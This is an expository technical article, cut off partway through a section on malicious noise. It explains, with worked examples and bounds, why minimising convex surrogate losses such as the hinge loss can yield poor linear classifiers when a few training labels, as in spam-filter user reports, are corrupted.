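# Why minimising a convex loss such as the hinge loss can give a bad linear classifier when a few training labels are corrupted

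## Linear classifiers, surrogate losses, margins and corrupted labels

A linear classifier sorts examples into two classes using a weighted sum of numbers that describe each example. In spam filtering, a standard use, these can be numbers such as how often each dictionary word occurs in an email. The filter multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and marks the email as spam if the total is positive. Training means choosing the weights, and much of the training data comes from users who press a "spam" or "not spam" button. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) describes such a filter, built on 3.2 million emails from 400,000 users. Google also relies on user reports to train Gmail's filters (Kumaran, 2022, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*).

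Some of those reports are false. Even honest users typically get 5% or more of their labels wrong, according to *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance* (Cormack and Mojdeh). Spammers also add errors deliberately. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described bots that vote "not spam" from hijacked webmail accounts, and its method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. At the time, the filter included a large linear classifier.

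Suppose some set of weights agrees with 95% of the reports and disagrees only with the false ones. Standard training may not find those weights, because it minimises a smoother substitute for the number of mistakes, and different weights may minimise that substitute. The trained filter could therefore get far more than 5% of emails wrong.

### Scores and mistakes

Each example is a point x in d-dimensional space with a label y, either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and an offset b, and labels x by the sign of the score w·x + b. The points with score zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with one predicted class on each side, which is why much of the literature calls the classifier a halfspace.

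The signed score of an example is its score multiplied by its label, z = y(w·x + b). It is positive when the classifier agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees, and its size grows with the example's distance from the boundary. The zero-one error is the share of examples on which the classifier disagrees with the given label. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) counts a score of exactly zero as a mistake for either label, so a classifier that scores every point zero has an error of 100%.

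If some linear classifier gets every label right, linear programming can find one efficiently, because requiring a signed score of at least 1 on every example gives a system of linear inequalities in w and b. A single false label can leave this system without a solution. The natural next goal is to find the classifier with the fewest mistakes, but this is computationally hard in general.

Finding that classifier is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every data set would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, cite Johnson and Preparata (1978) for this result. Settling for an approximate answer does not help much. Amaldi and Kann proved it NP-hard to get within a factor of 261/262 of the greatest possible number of correct labels,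 and later work by Guruswami and Raghavendra, among others, lowered the factor to anything above one half. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) recount these results in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* and prove a stronger one. Even when a conjunction of features (a special kind of linear classifier) matches 99% of the labels, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that matches 51%, and giving every example the more common label already matches at least 50%. Ben-David and Simon (2000) showed that the problem remains hard when the learner only has to compete with classifiers that keep a margin. These theorems cover learners that must return a linear classifier. For learners free to return any rule, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) derives hardness from an assumption about random logical formulas. The problem remains hard even when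 the features have a standard Gaussian distribution. For that case, Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, proved under a widely believed cryptographic assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best error, for any c > 0.

### Convex surrogates

The zero-one error is hard to minimise because it is a step: as a function of the signed score it equals 1 up to zero and then drops to 0. Nudging the weights usually changes nothing, so the error gives no hint about which direction to move in. A convex function behaves much better. A function φ is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, or in symbols

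φ(λs + (1 − λ)t) ≤ λφ(s) + (1 − λ)φ(t) for all s and t and every λ between 0 and 1.

The step fails this test. It equals 1 at z = −1 and 0 at z = 3, and the line between those two points has height 0.8 at z = −0.2, where the step still equals 1.

Training with a surrogate loss means choosing w and b to minimise the average of φ(z) over the examples. Each signed score z is linear in w and b, so if φ is convex, the average is also convex in w and b. Every local minimum is then global, so a descent method cannot get stuck at a worse one. Convex surrogates are useful because they replace an intractable search with a routine one, but they measure something other than the number of mistakes.

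| Loss | Formula | z = −10 | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one (not convex) | 1 if z ≤ 0, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 121 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 10.00 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 22,026 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Linear | 1 − z | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

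Support vector machines use the hinge loss, logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many weak ones, uses the exponential loss. The linear loss, also known as the unhinged loss, keeps falling as the signed score rises, so it has a minimum only if something else limits the size of the weights. Attenberg and colleagues trained their spam filter with the squared loss (1 − z)². This loss equals the squared hinge loss up to z = 1 and then rises, so an example that the classifier gets right by a wide distance still adds to the total loss.

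Here, a surrogate loss is any convex function of the signed score. Zhang's lecture notes, *Convex Relexation of ERM*, also require the function to be non-increasing, to equal 1 at zero, and never to fall below the zero-one loss. The logistic loss meets these conditions only after division by ln 2, and the linear loss does not meet them.

The column for z = −10 matters most for corrupted labels. An example far on the wrong side of the boundary counts as one mistake, just like an example barely on the wrong side. But at z = −10 its hinge loss equals the total for eleven examples at z = 0, and its exponential loss equals the total for 22,026. Minimising the total loss can therefore lead to many mistakes with small losses in order to reduce one large loss. If the large loss comes from a false label, the resulting classifier can be very bad.

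### The margin

The room for such trades depends on how close the correctly labelled points lie to the boundary. Distances matter only relative to the scale of the data, so we assume that every point lies in the unit ball, at distance at most 1 from the origin. A linear classifier has margin M on a set of examples if it labels them all correctly and they all lie at least M from its boundary. We write B = 1/M, so a margin of 0.1 means B = 10.

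Most of the proofs use an equivalent form of this condition, in which the weight vector has length at most B = 1/M and every signed score is at least 1. If a classifier has margin M, and w and b are scaled so that w has length 1, the signed score of each point is its distance from the boundary, so it is at least M. Multiplying both w and b by B then gives a weight vector of length B and signed scores of at least B × M = 1. This changes no predicted labels, because B is positive. Conversely, if the weight vector has length at most B and a point's signed score is at least 1, the point lies at least 1/B = M from the boundary.

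The rescaling changes the surrogate loss but not the classifier's decisions. For two points at distance 0.1 from the boundary, one on the right side and one on the wrong side, the hinge losses are 0.9 and 1.1 with weights of length 1, and 0 and 2 with weights of length 10. Lengthening the weights reduces the loss on correctly classified examples until it reaches zero, and increases the loss on misclassified ones. At length B, every example that satisfies the margin condition has a hinge loss of zero.

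Some papers append a constant coordinate to every point, so that the offset b becomes one more weight. The result is called a homogeneous halfspace, meaning one whose boundary passes through the origin.

### Who corrupts what

Results about corrupted data depend heavily on what kinds of corruption are allowed. Under random label noise, each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) traces this model to Angluin and Laird (1988). Users who occasionally press the wrong button when labelling emails roughly fit the model, at least if they are equally likely to slip on any email.

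Under adversarial label noise, an adversary can flip up to a share η of the labels but cannot change the points. Awasthi and colleagues have the adversary choose a distribution of false labels before the learner draws any examples. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, lets the adversary flip any share η of the labels in a finite data set. The model requires only that some linear classifier disagrees with at most a share η of the labels, so it also covers data that nobody has tampered with but no linear classifier fits perfectly. Researchers usually call that setting agnostic learning.

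Under malicious noise, the adversary can choose the points as well as the labels. For each example, with probability η, the adversary may supply any point with any label; otherwise the learner receives a clean example. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) adopts a definition in which the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the full history of the learning algorithm. Shen calls this possibly the strongest kind of noise. Some attacks on spam filters are more like malicious noise than label flipping. For example, a spammer who writes an email and then has bots vote "not spam" on it controls both the words and the label.

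Massart noise is one intermediate model, in which an adversary controls the labels of a randomly chosen η fraction of the points (*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, 2025).

### Which labels to measure against

A filter trained on some false reports has two error rates, one against the reports and one against the truth. If the adversary only flips labels, the two rates differ by at most the share of labels flipped, because each flip changes the count of mistakes by one. If 50 labels out of 1,000 are false, a filter with a 5% error against the reports has an error between 0% and 10% against the truth. A filter that disagrees with half of the reports is therefore bad by either measure. The distinction matters for finer claims, such as the claim that the true error is smaller than the share of false labels.

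Under malicious noise, an invented point may have no true label, so Shen, like Awasthi and colleagues, measures success on fresh clean examples instead. Talwar notes that an error of about η on the mixed data can mean an error of up to about η/(1 − η) on the clean part, because all the mistakes could fall there. For η = 5%, that is 5.3%. No method can guarantee a lower error without further assumptions about the data.

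The right measure depends on where the disagreement comes from. Talwar argues that if bots cast the false votes, only the error on genuine users' mail matters. If the features cannot separate the classes, there is no hidden clean version of the labels, and we should minimise the error on the whole distribution. Spam data contains both kinds of disagreement. Attenberg and colleagues point out that honest users disagree about newsletters and business email.

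### Notation

Let the corrupted share ν be the fraction of examples that the best linear classifier gets wrong, or gets right by less than the margin M. Without a margin condition, ν is the least zero-one error that any linear classifier achieves. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) and many other papers write this error as opt. Papers that start from a noise process write η for the noise rate, and many write γ for the margin. If the clean data has margin M and an adversary flips a share η of the labels, then ν is at most η, because the classifier that achieves this margin on the clean data fails only on the flipped examples. ν can be smaller than η, since another classifier may fit some of the false labels.

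The error guarantee of a loss is the largest zero-one error that a minimiser of the loss can have, over all data sets on which some linear classifier matches all the labels except a corrupted share of at most ν. Ben-David and colleagues, who introduced this guarantee, measure the error against the given labels, including the corrupted ones. Minimising the zero-one error itself would give a guarantee of at most ν, so any excess over ν is worst-case error added by using the surrogate.

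## How a few wrong labels can reverse a classifier when there is no margin

The size of the error guarantee depends on what we assume about the margin. Suppose we assume only that some linear classifier disagrees with at most a share ν of the labels. The points it gets right can then lie arbitrarily close to its boundary. Ben-David and colleagues write the error guarantee for a loss φ in this case as EG(φ, ν).

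Their Proposition 1 is that EG(φ, ν) = 1 for every convex function φ and every ν > 0. Even if only one label in a million is false, the linear classifier that minimises the loss can disagree with almost every label, while another linear classifier disagrees with only one in a million. When some linear classifier gets every label right, the minimum hinge loss is zero, and a classifier with zero hinge loss makes no mistakes. The error guarantee for the hinge loss therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as ν is positive.

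Ben-David and colleagues note that Long and Servedio (2008) had essentially shown this for boosting. That paper, on random label noise, led to a separate dispute over whether the loss or the linear class causes the failure. The proof by Ben-David and colleagues needs only one dimension and four points.

### Four points on a line

The examples are at −1, −M, M and 1, where M is a small positive number. Each example's true label is the sign of its position, and only the two outer examples are mislabelled.

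| Position | Given label | Share of the data | Count out of 1,000 if ν = 0.01 | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 (false) | ν/2 | 5 | −w + b |
| 1 | −1 (false) | ν/2 | 5 | −w − b |
| M | +1 | (1 − ν)/2 | 495 | Mw + b |
| −M | −1 | (1 − ν)/2 | 495 | Mw − b |

With b = 0, any positive w gives the true rule, which differs from the training labels only where they are false, so its error is ν. Any negative w gives the reverse rule, which matches only the false labels, so its error is 1 − ν.

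The offset b drops out because of the symmetry. The two false examples have signed scores −w + b and −w − b, whose midpoint is −w. A convex function's average over two points is at least its value at their midpoint, so these two examples cost least when b = 0. The same holds for the two true examples, whose midpoint is Mw. Whatever w is, then, b = 0 is at least as good as any other offset, and we only need to minimise

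L(w) = νφ(−w) + (1 − ν)φ(Mw).

This function is convex in w, so its slope at w = 0 tells us on which side the minimum lies. If φ is differentiable at zero with φ′(0) < 0, as all the surrogates in common use are, the slope is

L′(0) = −νφ′(0) + (1 − ν)Mφ′(0) = |φ′(0)| × (ν − (1 − ν)M).

When M < ν/(1 − ν), this is positive, so the average loss falls as w moves below zero and never gets below L(0) for positive w. Every minimiser therefore has a negative w and reverses the true rule. When M > ν/(1 − ν), every minimiser has a positive w. The loss function enters only through the factor |φ′(0)|, which can't change the sign, so the classifier reverses at the same threshold for the hinge, squared, logistic and exponential losses.

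This gives an error of 1 − ν, slightly less than the 1 in Proposition 1. But EG(φ, ν) covers every data set whose best error is at most ν, so we can build the same four points with a much smaller share of false labels, and a smaller M to match. The minimiser's error then gets as close to 1 as we like.

Proposition 1 also covers convex losses that don't have a negative slope at zero, and these do no better. If the loss is smallest at zero, giving every point a score of zero minimises the average, and a zero score counts as a mistake for either label. If the loss rises at zero, minimising it favours mistakes. A loss with a kink at zero and a negative slope on each side still reverses the classifier on the four points, but at a smaller M.

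### The hinge loss with 1% of labels wrong

For ν = 0.01 the threshold is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The table gives the average hinge loss of three classifiers, with negative, zero and positive weights, for one value of M below the threshold and one above it. The correct classifier in the last row has weight 1/M, the smallest weight at which the true examples have zero hinge loss.

| Classifier | M = 0.005 | M = 0.05 |
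|---|---|---|
| Reversed, w = −1 | 0.99495 | 1.0395 |
| Zero, w = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, w = 1/M | 2.01 | 0.21 |

When M = 0.005, the minimiser is w = −1. The mislabelled examples then have a signed score of exactly 1 and a hinge loss of 0, while each correctly labelled example has a signed score of −0.005 and a loss of 1.005. The average loss is 0.99 × 1.005 = 0.99495. This classifier disagrees with the given labels on the 99% of examples that are labelled correctly and agrees with them on the 1% that are mislabelled, so it gets the true label of every example wrong.

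The correct classifier with w = 200 makes one mistake in a hundred, and its hinge loss is twice as high. Each false example has a signed score of −200 and a loss of 201, so the 1% of false examples contribute 2.01 to the average. A smaller weight reduces that loss but adds loss on the true examples. No positive weight brings the average below 1.

At M = 0.05, the minimiser is w = 20, with an average loss of 0.01 × 21 = 0.21 and an error of 1%. Increasing the true examples' distance from the boundary from 0.005 to 0.05 changes the minimiser from the worst possible classifier to the best one, although the labels and the share of false ones stay the same.

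Other losses choose different weights but change sign at the same place:

| Loss | Minimising w at M = 0.005 | Minimising w at M = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 | 20 |
| Squared and squared hinge | −0.50 | 3.17 |
| Logistic | −1.11 | 27.5 |
| Exponential | −0.70 | 1.52 |

The linear loss has a minimum only if we cap the length of the weights. The minimiser then has the maximum allowed length and is on the same side as the minimisers of the other losses.

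### Why the far points win

Near w = 0, an example at x with label y contributes φ′(0)yx to the slope of the total loss, so it pushes w in the direction of yx with a force proportional to its distance from the origin. With 1,000 examples and M = 0.005, the ten wrongly labelled examples push w in the negative direction with a total force of 10 × 1 = 10 (in units of |φ′(0)|), while the 990 correctly labelled ones push it in the positive direction with a force of only 990 × 0.005 = 4.95. At M = 0.05 the positive force is 49.5, so w moves in the positive direction. The zero-one error ignores distance, so at either value of M a positive w makes 10 errors and a negative w makes 990.

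We might hope for a loss that gives up on a point once it is far on the wrong side. No convex loss with a negative slope at zero can do this. A convex function never runs below its tangent line, so for a negative signed score z,

φ(z) ≥ φ(0) + |φ′(0)| × |z|.

The charge for a misclassified point therefore grows at least in proportion to the size of its score.

Capping the hinge loss at 1 removes the problem, but the loss is then no longer convex. The capped loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − z)), is a case of the ρ-margin loss listed in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025). At M = 0.005 the correct classifier with w = 200 has an average capped loss of 0.01, and the reversed one with w = −1 has 0.99, so the minimiser is now correct. But the average is flat at 0.99 for every w below −1 and rises from there to 1 at w = 0, so a descent method that starts at any negative weight will end up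 at the reversed classifier and stay there.

Some standard precautions make no difference:

- **More data.** Only the shares appear in the calculation, so a million examples in the same proportions give the same minimiser as a thousand.
- **A penalty on long weights.** Training often adds a multiple of w² to the loss. This penalty has zero slope at w = 0, so it leaves the sign of L′(0) alone. It shortens the weights of the reversed classifier without turning it around.
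- **Scaling every point to length 1.** If the features are raw word counts, the far points are long emails, and dividing each example by its length looks like a natural fix. But we can rebuild the example in the plane with every point on the unit circle. Put the false examples at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the true ones at (−M, h) and (M, h), where h = √(1 − M²). The symmetry argument now removes both the offset and the second weight, and what remains is the same function L(w).

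The example depends on false labels outnumbering true ones in the far region. If another 1% of the examples sat at −1 and 1 with true labels, they would exactly cancel the pull of the false ones, and the inner points would give w the correct sign, however small M is. An adversary who can only flip labels needs data in which some far points have few correctly labelled points near them. Proposition 1 describes the worst data set and does not show how often real data look like this.

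### Isn't the hinge loss consistent?

This seems to conflict with well-known theorems. Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, proved that support vector machines with the hinge loss can be universally consistent. This means that, for every distribution of the data, their error converges to the lowest error any function can achieve as the sample grows. The result covers distributions with false labels and the four-point example.

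Steinwart's theorem does not cover plain linear classifiers, because it requires a universal kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel, whose score functions can approximate any continuous function. The theorem also requires the penalty on complex functions to shrink to zero at a suitable rate as the sample grows.

The theory behind results of this kind looks at one point at a time. Let p be the probability that an example at x has the label +1. If the classifier gives x the score s, its expected loss there is

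C(s) = pφ(s) + (1 − p)φ(−s).

Predicting the more common label at x gives the lowest error there, so the score should be positive if p > 1/2 and negative if p < 1/2. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every p other than 1/2, the least possible value of C(s) is larger when s must be zero or have the wrong sign than when s can take any value. Minimising such a loss at a single point always gives the right prediction there.

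For example, if 70% of the labels at some point are +1, the hinge loss gives C(s) = 1 − 0.4s for scores between −1 and 1, and C reaches its minimum of 0.6 at s = 1. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) derives the best score for each common loss: always +1 or −1 for the hinge loss, 2p − 1 for the squared loss, ln(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic loss and half of that for the exponential loss. All of these scores have the right sign.

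In *Large margin classifiers*, a shorter version of their work, Bartlett and colleagues state that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and φ′(0) < 0. This condition is sufficient because the slope of C at zero is (2p − 1)φ′(0). If p > 1/2, the slope is negative, so the minimum lies at a positive score.

We used this same condition to show the reversal. At a single point, a negative slope at zero makes the classifier predict the majority label. When four points have to share one weight, the same slope makes the classifier follow the labels with the larger total of distance times count, which can be the false ones. Calibration therefore does not prevent the reversal on the four points.

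Bartlett and colleagues turn the pointwise property into a bound on the error of any score function f:

ψ(error of f − least possible error) ≤ average loss of f − least possible average loss.

Here ψ is an increasing function that depends on the loss. For the hinge loss ψ(t) = t, so the excess error is at most the excess hinge loss. For the squared loss ψ(t) = t², so an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 0.1. In both places "least possible" means the least over all measurable functions, which in practice means all functions. Bartlett and colleagues say they make this assumption to set aside errors due to a limited function class.

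An unrestricted function can equal the given label at each of the four points, taking the values +1 at −1, −1 at −M, +1 at M and −1 at 1. Its hinge loss is zero and it agrees with every given label, so no function can do better on these labels. Against the true labels it is wrong on 1% of the examples, because it reproduces the false ones. Even a cubic score such as x(1/2 − x²), multiplied by a large enough constant, has zero hinge loss. A linear score can't match all four labels because it changes sign at most once along the line, and the labels change three times.

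The bound also applies to the linear classifiers. The least possible error and the least possible hinge loss are both zero, so the bound reduces to error ≤ hinge loss. For the reversed classifier at M = 0.005, this gives 0.99 ≤ 0.99495, which is almost an equality. For the correct classifier with w = 200, it gives 0.01 ≤ 2.01. The theorem holds in both cases, but it gives no reason to expect the classifier with the smaller hinge loss to have the smaller error.

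### When the best classifier is linear

Zhang's calibration argument applies to linear classifiers only if a linear function minimises the surrogate loss at every point. It isn't enough for the best classifier of the noisy data to be linear, which is roughly how Ben-David and colleagues describe the condition, because a linear function with the right signs may be far from the function that minimises the surrogate.

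A small example shows the difference. Take 1,000 examples on a line:

- 450 at 0.01, all with the label +1
- 450 at −0.01, all with the label −1
- 100 at 1, of which 60 have the label +1 and 40 have the label −1

No function can have an error below 4%, since it must disagree with at least 40 of the labels at 1. The linear classifier with its boundary at zero has this error. But the linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss has w at about 1.98 and b at about −0.98, which puts its boundary near 0.495. It labels all the examples at 0.01 as negative, so its error is 49%, and its average hinge loss is 0.96. The classifier with w = 100 and b = 0 has the lowest possible error but an average hinge loss of 4.04, because each of the 40 minority labels at 1 has a hinge loss of 101.

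The function that minimises the hinge loss at every point equals −1 at −0.01 and 1 at both 0.01 and 1. No straight line passes through these three points.

Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove a general version of this failure in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. The weights that minimise a convex loss over linear functions can be almost at right angles to the best weights, even when the best of all classifiers is linear and the loss is consistent over all functions.

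As a remedy, they propose collecting many independent labels for each point and training on the majority vote. As the number of labels per point grows, minimising the surrogate over linear functions becomes consistent if the best classifier is linear and no point has evenly split labels. In the example just given, the majority vote at 1 is +1, so after relabelling a linear classifier fits all the data, and minimising the hinge loss finds one. Voting doesn't help with the original four points, because every label at −1 and 1 is false and so the majority label is false too. The remedy therefore works well when users honestly disagree about an email, but poorly when bots cast most of the votes.

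### Restricting the predictions but not the scores

The trouble on the four points comes from requiring a linear score, since restricting the classifier to a single boundary is harmless by itself. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) separates these restrictions by first limiting only which sets of points the classifier may label positive. The scores can take any values between −1 and 1 with the appropriate signs. Minimising the hinge loss then always gives the best classifier among those allowed, even if a better one exists outside the allowed set. This is because, after choosing the best score of each sign, the difference in expected hinge loss between labelling a point positive and labelling it negative is 1 − 2p, which is also the difference in error. For the exponential, logistic and squared losses, the two differences are not proportional,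 and minimising those losses can give the wrong classifier.

If the score on the four points is +1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other, the correct rule has an average hinge loss of 0.02 and the reversed rule has 1.98. These losses are exactly twice the rules' errors and don't depend on the distance M. But such step-shaped scores don't form a convex set, and in many dimensions, minimising the hinge loss over them is the original problem of minimising mistakes.

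Kitagawa and colleagues find an intermediate case where the hinge loss is consistent. If we know that higher feature values never make a positive label less likely, we can search over all non-decreasing score functions between −1 and 1. This set is convex, and linear programming can handle the search. On the four points, minimising the hinge loss over this set gives the correct rule. If the scores must also be linear, consistency is no longer guaranteed, as their three-point example shows.

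### Consistency bounds for restricted classes

Since 2022 a line of work has tried to build the function class into the theory from the start. Zhong, whose thesis collects many of the results, says that consistency over all functions is "not relevant" when the learner uses a restricted class, and replaces it with what are called H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the class. For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, when the limit on the size of the offset is at least 1, the bound for a classifier h is

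error of h − best linear error + G₀₁ ≤ hinge loss of h − best linear hinge loss + G_hinge.

The two extra terms are minimizability gaps. For either loss, the gap is the lowest average loss that a single linear classifier can achieve, minus the lowest average we could get by choosing a new linear classifier for each position. If G_hinge were zero, the bound would guarantee that a classifier with the least hinge loss also has the least error.

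On the four points the gaps are as large as they can be. A linear classifier can fit any one position with zero loss, so the second part of each gap is zero. At M = 0.005 that leaves G_hinge = 0.99495 and G₀₁ = 0.01. For the hinge minimiser the bound then reduces to

error of h ≤ 0.99495.

The actual error is 0.99, so the bound is correct but almost uninformative. At M = 0.05, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.21, while the actual error is 0.01. Both bounds equal the minimiser's hinge loss, so we could have obtained them just from the fact that the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss.

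*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that the gap is zero for the class of all measurable functions, and that in general it is at most the approximation error, which is the difference between the lowest average loss in the class and the lowest over all functions. On the four points, the gap equals the approximation error. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) uses the same framework to study new losses and describes these bounds as strictly stronger than ordinary consistency.

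H-consistency bounds are stronger in some respects. They apply to classifiers that only approximately minimise the loss, which is what training on a finite sample produces, and they include the older theorems as the special case of unrestricted functions. Zhong also calls them significantly stronger than the margin-based guarantees that Ben-David and colleagues studied, but that's hard to accept when labels are corrupted. An H-consistency bound contains the gap as an unknown, and doesn't show how large the gap can become when a small share of the labels are false. Proposition 1 implies that without further assumptions the gap can then be close to 1. To get a useful limit on the error, we need a reason to expect the best linear classifier to have a small hinge loss, and a margin that is large compared with the corrupted share provides one.

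## How a margin limits the damage

The four-point example works for tiny ν only because the true examples can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. A fixed margin M prevents this. Ben-David and colleagues therefore define a second error guarantee, EG(φ, ν, B), with B = 1/M. It covers every data set in the unit ball on which some linear classifier with weights of length at most B gives a signed score of at least 1 to all but a share ν of the examples. The guarantee is the largest zero-one error that a minimiser of φ can have on any of these data sets. The margin condition restricts only the data, so the minimiser's weights can have any length.

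The margin doesn't help unless ν is small compared with it. In the four-point example with ν = 1/(B + 1), the effects of the true and false examples cancel exactly. A score of zero everywhere then minimises the loss and has an error of 100%. So EG(φ, ν, B) = 1 for every convex loss once ν reaches 1/(B + 1), which is about 1% for M = 0.01.

### An upper bound for the hinge loss

For smaller ν, the hinge loss has a useful guarantee. Let h be a linear classifier that minimises the average hinge loss, and let g be one that meets the margin condition on all but a share ν of the examples. Assume that all of g's scores lie in [−B, B]. Then

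error of h ≤ hinge loss of h ≤ hinge loss of g ≤ (B + 1)ν.

The error of h is at most its hinge loss because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake. The hinge loss of h is at most that of g because h minimises it. The hinge loss of g is zero on examples with a signed score of at least 1, and at most 1 − (−B) = B + 1 on each of the others.

With ν = 0.001 and B = 100, the minimiser gets at most 10.1% of the labels wrong, which is 101 times the share of corrupted labels. Without a margin, the error can reach 100% at the same ν. No smaller multiple of ν would bound the error for every ν, because at ν = 1/(B + 1) the bound is 100% and the error in the four-point example reaches it.

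The assumption about scores always holds when the boundary passes through the origin, because points in the unit ball then have scores no larger than the length of the weight vector. An offset can push some scores beyond B. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) allow for this in *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods* and get a factor of 2B + 1 from the same argument.

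Training on a finite sample adds a further error. For support vector machines whose weight vector has length at most B, Ben-David and colleagues bound the expected error on new data by 2(B + 1)ν plus a term of order B²/n, where n is the number of training examples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features. With B = 100, the second term becomes small only when n is well above 10,000.

### Three groups of points

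Could a different convex loss do much better? Ben-David and colleagues prove that none can. For every convex loss φ,

EG(φ, ν, B) ≥ min{ν(B + 1)/2, 1/2}.

The hinge loss therefore has a guarantee within a factor of 2 of the best possible. The proof uses three groups of points on a line. The counts in the table are for ν = 0.01, M = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

| Position | Given label | Share | Count out of 1,000 |
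|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 (false) | ν | 10 |
| −M | −1 | β | 50 |
| M | +1 | 1 − β − ν | 940 |

The classifier with score x/M has its boundary at zero and meets the margin condition everywhere except on the false examples. The scores f(x) = 1 − w(M − x), for w between 0 and 1/M, all equal 1 at x = M, so the large group always has zero hinge loss. At w = 1/M the score is x/M. At w = 0 the score is 1 everywhere, so the classifier labels every point +1.

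The false examples have a score of 1 − w(1 + M) and a hinge loss of w(1 + M). The minority at −M has a score of 1 − 2wM and, because its label is −1, a hinge loss of 2 − 2wM. The average loss is therefore

νw(1 + M) + β(2 − 2wM) = 2β + w(ν(1 + M) − 2βM).

The slope ν(1 + M) − 2βM is positive when β < ν(1 + M)/(2M) = ν(B + 1)/2. The lowest loss in this family is then at w = 0.

With the numbers in the table, ν(B + 1)/2 is 0.055, slightly more than β. The constant classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.10 and an error of 5%, while the correct one has a loss of 0.11 and an error of 1%. If +1 means spam, the trained filter marks every email as spam. In the four-point example, corrupting 1% of the labels does no harm at this margin.

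We still have to rule out lines outside this family. Since the average loss is convex, we need only check small changes to the constant score, and only changes that lower the score at −M can help. A line that pivots at M is in the family we just examined. A line that pivots at −1 lowers the score at M by more than at −M, and the group at M is much larger, so this doesn't reduce the average loss. Every other small change that lowers the score at −M does at least as badly as some mixture of these two.

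An offset makes the worst case worse. If the minority moves to 0.8 and the large group to 1, while the false examples stay at −1, the best boundary is at 0.9. The margin is still 0.1, but the false examples are almost twice as far from the boundary as before. The constant classifier then has a lower hinge loss than the correct one for any β below νB. With β = 0.09, the losses are 0.18 for the constant classifier and 0.20 for the correct one, so the minimiser has an error of 9%.

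### Extending the lower bound to every convex loss

To extend the argument from the hinge loss to any convex loss φ, Ben-David and colleagues bound φ from below by a stretched hinge loss max(0, 1 − z/γ), with γ > 0. A classifier with fewer than β mistakes has a stretched hinge loss of at least β + ν(B + 1)/2, so its loss under φ is at least that large. A small positive constant score has a loss below 1. They close the remaining gap by replacing φ(z) with φ(kz) for a large k, which changes the length of the best weight vector but not its predictions.

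The paper only sketches parts of this proof. A hinge loss of that form lies below φ only if φ(0) is at least 1 and φ is never negative, and the proof doesn't state either condition. One case relies on φ falling to zero for large scores, which convexity doesn't guarantee. In another case, k depends on the distance between a classifier and the points it gets wrong. That distance varies between classifiers, and the proof doesn't show that a single k works for all of them.

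The theorem is still correct for losses with a negative slope at zero, and we can prove it directly from the same three groups. Call −φ′(z) the pull of an example with signed score z. It is the rate at which the example's loss falls as its signed score rises, and because φ is convex, it never increases with z. Let a, c and d be the pulls at −1, −M and M. At a minimum, small changes to b and w have no first-order effect on the average loss, so

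νa + (1 − β − ν)d = βc (from b),

νa = Mβc + M(1 − β − ν)d (from w).

Eliminating d gives β = (a/c) × ν(B + 1)/2.

Now suppose a minimiser labels the minority at −M correctly, so that the score there is negative. If w ≥ 0, the score at −1 is at least as low. The false examples then have a negative signed score and the minority a positive one, so a ≥ c and β is at least ν(B + 1)/2. If w < 0, the classifier gets the large group wrong, and the two equations require β ≥ (1 − ν)(1 + M)/2. This is more than ν(B + 1)/2 as long as ν < 1/(B + 1). So for any β below ν(B + 1)/2, every minimiser gets the whole minority wrong. (Where φ has a corner, the pull can be any value between the slopes on its two sides, and the argument still works.)

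### An adversary who can add points

Long and Servedio, in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (2011), found the same dependence on the margin at about the same time. They study malicious noise at rate η, where the adversary supplies both points and labels. The learner succeeds if its error on clean data is at most a target ε. They prove that a learner that minimises a convex loss can fail once η reaches 16εM, where M is the margin.

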